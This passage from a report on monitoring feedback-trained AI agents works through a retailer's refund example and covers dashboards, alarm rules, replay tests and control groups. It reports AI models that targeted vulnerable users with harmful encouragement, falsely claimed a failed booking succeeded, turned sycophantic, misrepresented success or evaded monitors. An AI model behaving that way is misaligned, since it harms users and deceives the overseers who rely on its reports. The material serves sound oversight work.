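The first sum is the change in performance with the mix held fixed, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−14) = −3.6 points. The second is the effect of the new mix, 0.12 × 94 − 0.12 × 45 = +5.9 points. They add up to the 2.3-point rise. A dashboard can show the success rate the new agent would have had with the old mix, 84.2%, beside the actual 90.1%.

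The mix of requests may change because of the problem the operator is trying to detect. Customers whose difficult requests go badly may stop sending them, which improves the average. The operator therefore needs to explain any fall in the share of complex requests separately.

This adjustment has limits, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. In a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky subjects, such as relationships, also made up a growing share of the sample. But the rate rose within those subjects too, so the shift in subjects could not explain the whole trend.

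That still left several explanations. The rise coincided with the release of new models but happened gradually over several months. Different people may have started to give feedback, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to complain about, so every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the rated ones. Holding the mix constant corrects only for the groups an operator has recorded.

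### A few users among many

An average over users can hide serious harm to a small group, and a model can learn to confine the harm to that group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users treated the model as a therapist and described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose background notes hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to act on the urge.

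Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the notes did not describe these users as gullible, so the model could rely on other cues.

Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to 80% of the vulnerable 2% of users. The harm rate across all users is then 1.6%. If each of these replies raises a rating from two stars to five, the average rating goes up by 0.048 stars. A separate line for the vulnerable group would show 80%, but only if someone had added that line to the dashboard.

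The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users), so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training improved benchmark scores but did not reduce the harm in the therapy setting. For this reason, Williams and colleagues warn against relying on population-level statistics and recommend inspecting flagged outputs from the kind of conversation the model was trained on, which for the retailer means its own traffic.

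A second setting is closer to the retailer's agents because the model used a tool. It had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered the training data to remove conversations that a judge model considered harmful, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip. A dashboard that counted only false claims would have shown the problem as fixed.

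These experiments date from 2024, and all their users were simulated. The same harmful behaviors emerged in larger models, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, but no one has repeated the full cycle of training and deployment with real vulnerable people, which would be hard to justify. Later evidence from real users supports only part of the argument. In the study of Claude, which covered 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

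Ratings fell below average only when users had acted on the model's words or judgements, which they often said they regretted. When users had apparently adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they did not know it was false. A team that looked for such conversations among the low ratings would therefore miss many of them, though these results do not show that Claude had learned to single anyone out.

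### Finding a group that nobody had thought of

Operators rarely know in advance which group to show separately. One way to find it is to trace an odd behaviour back to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the word was still uncommon enough that nobody was alarmed.

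With GPT-5.4, the habit became more noticeable, and this time the company split the mentions by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblins. Per response, this is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

The split led to the cause, which was a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher marks to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions increased during training in nearly the same proportion without it. Later models also learned from text that earlier ones had written, including text that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before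 anyone found the cause.

This is one of the few documented cases in which a production model drifted because of a reward and the reward was later traced. It involved single models and changes to weights, but it suggests a simple weekly query for the retailer. The query would take any behaviour that readers have noticed, such as the promise of money by tomorrow, and divide each group's share of it by that group's share of runs. The behaviour may be concentrated in one product line, one type of customer or one version of the instructions. Once the retailer has found the source, it should keep measuring the other groups.

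### The rewarded score as a measure of health

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a team judges a system by the same approval it was trained to get. The update involved one model in ChatGPT, not a multi-agent system, and the model was trained before release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

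Before release, the company ran its usual checks, including an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to different versions.

| Check | What it showed | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results | No, none of the launch tests measured it |
| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Hardly, because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
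| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Yes |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and the test then measured those ratings, among other signs that users were pleased. A good result confirmed that the training had worked, but it could not show whether pleasing users was good for them. The retailer would make the same mistake if it compared its agents with and without the shared memory and judged them by star ratings.

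OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. It therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against two sets of favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reports that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time and attributes the error to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

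Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites employees who say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The employees also say users of this version were more likely to return every day. In both accounts, people who read the model's replies noticed a problem that did not show up in the measurements.

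The restored version was not a clean baseline either, since it had sycophancy issues of its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. An operator who rolls back a model restores the earlier version's faults as well as its strengths.

It remains unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and has not published a test that removes the changes one at a time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every stage of fully open training pipelines and found that it arises mainly before preference training, in the initial training on text and in the imitation of example answers. This does not rule out that a new reward can make existing sycophancy worse, which is what OpenAI thinks happened.

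*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in training a model to earn "Love" reactions from users of a live service. The researchers randomly assigned users to three versions, which gave no, moderate or heavy weight to a prediction of that reaction, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The more weight the reaction had, the more often users gave it, so the version with the heaviest weight looked best on a chart of Love reactions. But when the researchers read the replies, they found that this version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily.

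An operator can test directly for sycophancy by sending the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counting how often the answer changes to match. The retailer could write pairs of probe requests that differ only in how upset the customer is. If the refund agent pays the angry customer on day 45 but refuses the calm one, something other than the refund policy is affecting its decisions.

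### A layout for the refund agents

The retailer's Monday screen could look like the table below. Its figures are invented and continue the refund example. Frequent customers are those who placed more than five orders in the year before week 1, so the group stays the same whatever the agents do.

| Part of the screen | Measure | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded score | Average rating of audited refund runs | 0.78 | 0.84 |
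| Reference score | Average audit score of the same runs | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Average | Improper refunds, share of all runs | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| By task | Improper refunds, share of ineligible requests | 7% | 33% |
| Worst task group | The same, 31 to 45 days after purchase | 10% | 60% |
| Worst user group | The same, frequent customers | 7% | 70% |
| Between agents | Improper refunds the reviewer caught | 60% | 9% |
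| Read by people | Traces with an improper refund | 2 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The dashboard should show the first two rows next to each other, on the same scale and for the same runs. It should also show the date of each score, because audits are slower than ratings and the reference score will often be older. Without the dates, a reader could take last month's good audit as confirmation of this week's good rating.

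The next four rows all describe the same 100 refunds. They make up one run in a hundred, a third of the ineligible requests, and well over half of those that arrive in the first two weeks after the deadline. Breaking the refunds down by group also helps investigators decide where to look. Returns just past the deadline may resemble eligible ones in the shared memory, and precedents that mention a loyal customer may carry over to other frequent buyers. The dashboard should show the number of requests behind each percentage, here 120 for the first group and 60 for the second.

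Every value has the frozen first-week value beside it, and a chart with a moving baseline can sit underneath for sudden changes.

The dashboard shows the reviewer's catch rate. It leaves out agreement between the agents, because agreement rose as the reviewer got worse. It also has no overall health score, since combining the rows into one number would make changes in the important ones harder to see.

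For the last row, people read 60 whole traces a week, from the customer's first message to the final reply, including what each agent retrieved. This takes ten hours, at ten minutes a trace. How the retailer picks the traces matters more than how many it picks. A random sample of 30 from all runs has only a 26% chance of including any of the week's improper refunds. Another 30 picked at random from the ineligible requests should include about ten. The first sample is still necessary because it is the only place where readers can come across a problem that nobody has defined yet. The retailer should keep the two samples apart when it estimates how common a problem is.

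Like the auditors, readers should not see the customer's rating first, and their form should leave room for remarks such as "polite, but I would not have wanted this reply". Someone with the authority to stop a change then has to answer each remark. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI made a similar commitment, saying it would block a launch based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good.

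### The cost of more breakdowns

Each line added to the dashboard is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the retailer divides its 300 ineligible requests a week into 20 groups of 15, and the true rate of improper refunds is one in fifteen in every group. In 78% of weeks, at least one group will show a rate of 20% or more by chance. A panel that always shows the worst group will therefore raise a false alarm in most weeks.

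Limits of three standard errors do not solve this, because they are accurate only for larger samples. In a group of 15, the limit is 26%, so four improper refunds are enough to cross it. This happens by chance in 1.5% of weeks, about 11 times as often as the usual formula predicts. With 20 groups, the team will get about 15 false alarms a year and will probably stop investigating alarms after a few months.

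The table compares three rules for these groups. The last column assumes that the rate in one group jumps from one in fifteen to one in five and stays there for the four weeks.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year, all 20 groups | Chance of catching the rise within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One week above the limit | 15 | 82% |
| Two weeks in a row above the limit | 0.2 | 28% |
| Four weeks combined, with a limit to match | 1.6 | 79% |

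Combining four weeks of data detects the rise almost as reliably as the weekly rule and causes about a tenth of the false alarms. However, the alarm can come only at the end of the four weeks, whereas the weekly rule has a one-in-three chance of catching the rise in the first week. Any of the rules would detect a change as large as the one among customers just past the deadline.

The retailer can also limit the number of lines that can raise an alarm. It might choose five or six in advance, including ineligible requests as a whole and the two or three groups where a mistake would do most harm, and leave the rest for people to browse. Someone who browses 200 breakdowns will almost always find a striking one, so a pattern found that way should appear again in the following weeks' data before anyone acts on it. Nobody needs to wait for a second case if the first is serious by itself, such as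 an agent telling a customer to ignore a recall notice.

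## Checking an alarm and the signal behind it

Suppose one of the retailer's charts raises an alarm about improper refunds, and an analyst has to explain it in week 12. The analyst should first rule out simpler causes from the records, then test the shared memory, an obvious suspect, in a copy of the system. Clearing the memory in the live system would be a poor test, because refunds might fall that week for another reason, such as the end of the holiday returns, and the agents would lose thousands of useful precedents.

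### Ruling out simpler causes

| Possible cause | What the analyst checks | Result in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty records | Whether logged refunds match payments from the bank account | They match |
| Different requests | The rate among requests equally long after purchase | It rose from 10% to 60% just past the deadline |
| Edited instructions or tools | Version numbers in the run records | Unchanged since week 1 |
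| Model update | The model's name, and a rerun of first-week requests with the first-week memory | Same name, and still 7% improper refunds |
| Different scoring | How the retailer decided that a refund was improper | By order date and written policy, without a judge model |

The rerun is worthwhile even when the model's name hasn't changed, because a supplier can have a problem that the version number doesn't reflect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again, so the error affected some users much more than others. An analyst who reran one bad conversation could easily have reached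 a correctly configured server and found nothing wrong, so reruns should cover many requests and different times of day.

If the alarm comes from a judge model's scores, the analyst also has to rule out a change in the judge, including one the supplier has not announced. To detect such changes, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that already have human scores.

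The set of fixed answers has to be large enough, and the judge has to rescore it often enough. In one test, Li made the judge harsher in 60 simulated streams of scores. With 200 answers and a rescoring after every five new items, the method attributed all 60 changes to the judge. With 50 answers and a quarter as many rescorings, it wrongly attributed 48 of the 60 to the system, because the harsher marks set off the quality alarm first.

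### A decline that product changes caused

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
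| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, in combination with other prompt changes |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The deletion bug was particularly hard to find, and identifying its cause took more than a week. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning both obscured it. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when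 engineers tested the public version.

The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The analyst can test the refund agents the same way, by changing one component and keeping the rest fixed.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of the analyses that users did themselves, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD. It found that Claude Code had moved from reading several files before an edit to editing almost at once, and that this shift began in late February, slightly before the first change on Anthropic's list. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread because Anthropic had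 stopped showing users the full reasoning, and outsiders cannot determine who was right.

User feedback played a part, since Anthropic lowered the default effort after users complained about long waits. But people made that decision once, and no feedback loop pushed the setting down further. Undoing the three changes fixed the problem, which clearing a memory of highly rated runs would not have done. In the refund example, by contrast, the rate keeps rising although the instructions and model are the same as in week 1, so there is no release to undo.

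### Replaying the same requests

To test the memory directly, the analyst can replay all 300 ineligible requests from week 12 through a copy of the system. The copy needs the order database as it was at the time and a dummy payment tool. The analyst changes one thing per replay. The results here are invented.

| Change in the replay | Improper refunds | What a large drop would mean |
|---|---|---|
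| None | 100 | The copy does not behave like the live system |
| First-week memory for both agents | 20 | Entries saved since week 1 caused the rise |
| Recent precedents replaced by neutral text of equal length | 22 | The content of the precedents matters, not just the length of the prompt |
| Earlier model or weights | Not needed, same version | An update or retraining caused the rise |
| Earlier instructions | Not needed, same version | An edit caused the rise |
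| Other agents' case summaries hidden | 97 | The refund agent was imitating other agents |

The drop from 100 to 20 is nearly nine standard errors, so one replay of each request is enough. If earlier weights had caused the drop instead, feedback could still be responsible, because the retailer might have retrained the model on its highest-rated runs. In that case, the training data would need to be fixed.

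The neutral text is necessary because removing precedents also shortens the prompt, which can itself change a model's behaviour. *The Memory Curse* (2026) used a similar control with agents playing a repeated cooperation game, replacing rounds in an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that this replacement raised cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4% in one model and by less in weaker ones.

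The analyst should replay all 300 requests, including those in which the agent correctly refused. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the 100 improper refunds would disappear in a second attempt even with the same memory. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this by also replaying the agent's original action from the same point:

effect of a change = success rate with the change − success rate in an unchanged replay

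If the unchanged replay had produced 92 improper refunds, the memory would account for 92 − 20 = 72 of them. Subtracting the 20 from the live figure of 100 instead would give 80, which overstates the effect by eight.

An unchanged replay also shows whether the copy is accurate, provided it is compared with the original run and not just with other copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared. None of the differences changed the final result, and the test involved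 no language model, so it does not show how much such errors matter in practice.

Exact agreement may be impossible with a supplier's model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that answers from hosted models vary even at the least random setting, so it compares the distribution of outcomes over many replays. The retailer can likewise compare rates instead of individual decisions.

Traces of the problem can also remain outside the memory. Suppose the refund agent wrote "refund promised" in a customer's order notes last week. An agent with the first-week memory would still read the note and might pay the refund because of it. To find the memory's full effect, the analyst also has to restore the notes to their state before the promise.

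### Causes that act together

Both the refund agent and the reviewer read the shared memory, so the analyst can also give the first-week version to one agent at a time. The results below assume that an agent given this version returns to its first-week behaviour.

| Agent with the first-week memory | Improper refunds proposed | Share the reviewer stops | Improper refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 110 | 9% | 100 |
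| Refund agent only | 50 | 9% | 45 |
| Reviewer only | 110 | 60% | 44 |
| Both | 50 | 60% | 20 |

Restoring the refund agent alone prevents 55 improper refunds, and restoring the reviewer alone prevents 56. These add up to 111, more than the actual rise of 80, because some refunds are counted in both figures.

Shah divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each component's effect over every order in which the components could be restored. Restoring the refund agent prevents 55 refunds if the analyst does it before restoring the reviewer and 24 if after, an average of 39.5. Restoring the reviewer prevents 56 refunds if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 40.5. The two averages add up to 80, and the effect of the memory is split about evenly between the two agents. Shah tested the method only on small artificial systems with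 a known cause, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of components.

Replays that change one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the refund agent sees the same bad precedent in the shared memory and in a summary from the billing agent. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the precedent would look harmless in each replay. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 24 failures in four-agent systems, in which single-change replays missed repairs that needed two changes. The paper's method uses the log of which messages depend on which others to choose which pairs of changes to test. It recovered every repair and needed an average of ten model calls per case instead of 21.

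Asking a strong model to read the trace and name the mistake takes less work than running a series of replays, but is less reliable. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Each model could replace one action, after which the original agent continued. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the unchanged replay, but five of the runs still failed whichever model chose the replacement. An analyst can therefore use a model's suggestion to decide which replay to try first, but still needs to run the replay.

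### A control group outside the loop

Replays show that the memory changed the decisions, but not that customers' ratings filled the memory with bad precedents. To test that, the retailer needs to set up a control group in week 1. It could randomly assign 10% of customers to a second set of agents with the same model and instructions, but with the memory frozen at its first-week version. These agents need separate notes and message channels so that they can't pick up habits from the other agents, and their runs should not be saved to the live memory.

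In week 12, the control group would receive about 30 ineligible requests. At the first-week rate, its agents would pay two of them, while the other agents would pay 90 of 270. That difference is about three standard errors. A supplier's update or a busy holiday season would affect both groups, so if the control group's rate had also climbed to a third, the retailer would look for a cause outside the memory. If it had climbed only halfway, the memory and something else would probably both be responsible.

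A third group could have a memory that grows at the same speed but saves runs at random instead of by rating. If this group's rate stayed near 7% while the ordinary group's climbed to 33%, the retailer would know that selecting runs by rating, rather than the memory's growth, had caused the rise. The retailer could then keep the memory and change the rule for saving runs.

The frozen memory will gradually become outdated, and customers in that group may get worse service. When the retailer changes its refund policy, it has to update the frozen memory by hand and record a new baseline. Like any baseline, the group can't be used to detect errors that were there at the start.

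### Planting drift to test the monitor

These checks explain an alarm after it has gone off. To learn how often the monitor would miss a real problem, the retailer has to create a problem on purpose, much as the CHERRL researchers planted a bias whose effect they could measure. It can run several dozen copies of the system with simulated customers. In half of them, it adds improper refunds to the memory on a known schedule. In the others, it adds the same number of correct decisions. The monitor's settings stay the same throughout, and the retailer calculates three figures:

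- the detection rate, which is the share of drifting copies with an alarm after the drift begins
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of steady copies with any alarm
- the delay between the start of the drift and the alarm

The retailer should report the delay along with the number of improper refunds paid during it, since those refunds are the cost of a late alarm. It should also report the detection rate. Otherwise, a monitor that misses every slow drift can look fast, because its average delay includes only the quick ones.

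Li's tests show how much monitors can differ on the same data. Each stream had 1,200 positions, and in the streams with a change, the judge changed at position 300. A common method compares recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, using a test with a 5% error rate. It raised false alarms in 75% of the streams with no change. In 16 of 60 streams with a change, it raised the alarm before the change.

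The error rate of such a test applies to a single look at the data. A team that tests once a week has a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year if the weeks are independent. Li avoids this with a running product that starts at 1:

W = Π (1 + λᵢ(q − gᵢ))

Here gᵢ is the latest gap between the judge's score and the human score, q is the usual gap, and λᵢ is a weight chosen from earlier data. If nothing has changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. Li tracked ten products, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100. This limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%.

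This monitor raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams and detected 97% of the cases in which a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the judge. A conventional chart tuned to a similar false alarm rate detected 8% of these replacements. The streams came from stored answers with human ratings, so these results don't measure how well the monitor detects agents that have learned from feedback.

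The planted drift must be as slight as the real problem might be. When Li used only 50 fixed answers and rescored them rarely, the monitor detected the lenient judge in 7% of cases. The retailer should therefore test a sudden jump, a 12-week rise and a year-long rise. It should plant some of these in a single group of requests, because in another of Li's tests, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

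Even if the monitor catches 60 out of 60 planted drifts, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. It could be much higher for kinds of drift that nobody planted.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector that checks individual runs has another problem when bad runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and the detector catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Among 10,000 runs, it catches 9 of the 10 bad ones and flags about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. Only 9 of the 109 alerts are right. In general,

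share of correct alerts = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of runs that are bad, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags. The next table uses the same detector throughout.

| Runs checked | Bad runs | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10,000, of which 1 in 100 is bad | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
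| 10,000, of which 1 in 50 is bad | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 300 ineligible requests in week 12 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 98% |

The retailer can avoid nearly all the false alerts by running the detector only on requests it knows are ineligible, as the last row shows. Lowering the false-flag rate also helps. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of good runs, nearly half the alerts in the first row would be correct. Catching all ten bad runs instead of nine would hardly change the share of correct alerts.

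Reviewing 109 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours, and only nine of them are real problems. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. For the same reason, the main measure in *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector of bad memories, reflects the share of alerts that are correct. Its tests use memories that researchers poisoned deliberately, so the results may not apply to memories that became bad because of ratings.

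A detector with many false alerts can still reveal drift. If bad runs rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the weekly count of alerts goes from 109 to 189, while the count typically varies by only about ten by chance. This works only if the false-flag rate stays the same. If a new style of writing raises that rate from 1% to 2%, the count rises to about 209 even if bad runs are no more common.

Base rates in real use vary widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them, and evasion of monitors in a similar share. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK. The two used different definitions and thresholds, so the retailer can't adopt either rate and has to estimate its own from a random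 sample of audited runs.

### Overrides, escalations and complaints

People who work with agents also produce signals when they stop an action, reverse a decision or complain. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic says that users' reports and reproducible examples allowed it to find the problems. These signals can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to measure.

*Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* (LaPosta, 2026), an extended abstract from an AAAI symposium, proposes using friction (repeated escalations, reversals, requests for exceptions, rework and disputes over blame) as an early warning of "illegibility". An organisation has this problem when it can no longer reconstruct how its agents reached a decision or who is responsible for it. Under the proposal, teams map the chain of decisions, look for gaps in explanation and ownership, trace these to a responsible person, and update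 their tests and escalation rules. If incidents still take as long to explain after two rounds, the teams redesign the workflow.

Time to explain and time to reverse a decision are useful measures, and the retailer could start recording both now. But the abstract contains no data, so there is no evidence yet that conflict rises before harm does. The abstract also excludes conflict caused by scarce resources or personal disputes. LaPosta argues that these exclusions make the approach falsifiable, but a team could use them to explain away any failure unless it classifies each conflict before it knows the outcome.

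In the refund example, the signal would weaken as the problem grew. Suppose the retailer escalates every disagreement between the refund agent and the reviewer about an ineligible request. The reviewer objected 30 times in week 1 and 10 times in week 12, so escalations would fall by two-thirds while improper refunds rose from 20 to 100. Complaints would probably fall too, because the refund agent would refuse fewer ineligible customers. Friction is a better warning when the agents' errors annoy someone who can object. The retailer should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in escalations as well as a rise.

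People's habits also change with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises Anthropic's data on Claude Code, where new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to a copy of Anthropic's study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A company's override rate could therefore nearly double as its staff gain experience, even if the agents don't change. The retailer should compare staff with similar experience and record the reason for each override.

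### The signals compared

| Signal | What it responds to | Evidence behind it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from a baseline | Any lasting change in behaviour | Mostly simulation, including Rath's index; field data from one interviewing agent | Also flags improvements, and misses errors present at the start |
| Gap between rewarded and reference score | Rising approval without better work | Laboratory training runs; field cases explained afterwards | Misses a bias that both scores share |
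| Group measures | Shared errors, copying and weak review | Laboratory tests, mostly with small models; field data on pricing software | Needs a log of every channel, and agreement may be harmless |
| Reasoning and probes | Plans or internal states linked to known shortcuts | Laboratory coding tasks; companies' reports on internal use | Misses unwritten reasoning and unfamiliar shortcuts |
| Overrides and complaints | Harm that someone notices and minds | Field cases such as Claude Code; no data for the AAAI proposal | Falls silent when the error pleases users |

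No published study appears to have validated any of these signals on a deployed multi-agent system that learns from feedback. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for production agents, reached an AUC of 0.92, but on synthetic test cases. Its users were its authors and a small private deployment, and the authors had not yet done a long-term study of real traces.

OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents is closer to a field test. IT Brief UK reports that over five months, the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but it cannot reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. Many of the 1,000 moderate alerts also came from staff deliberately testing the system. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, its author describes the main problem as an obsession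 with completing the task or seeming to do so. That resembles reward hacking, but these figures do not link it to feedback the agents received in use.

Validating the signal in the field would require a deployed group of agents, a control group outside the feedback loop and alarm rules fixed in advance. Auditors would have to check runs from weeks with and without alarms, without knowing which were which, because misalignment that the signal missed can only be found in the weeks without alarms.
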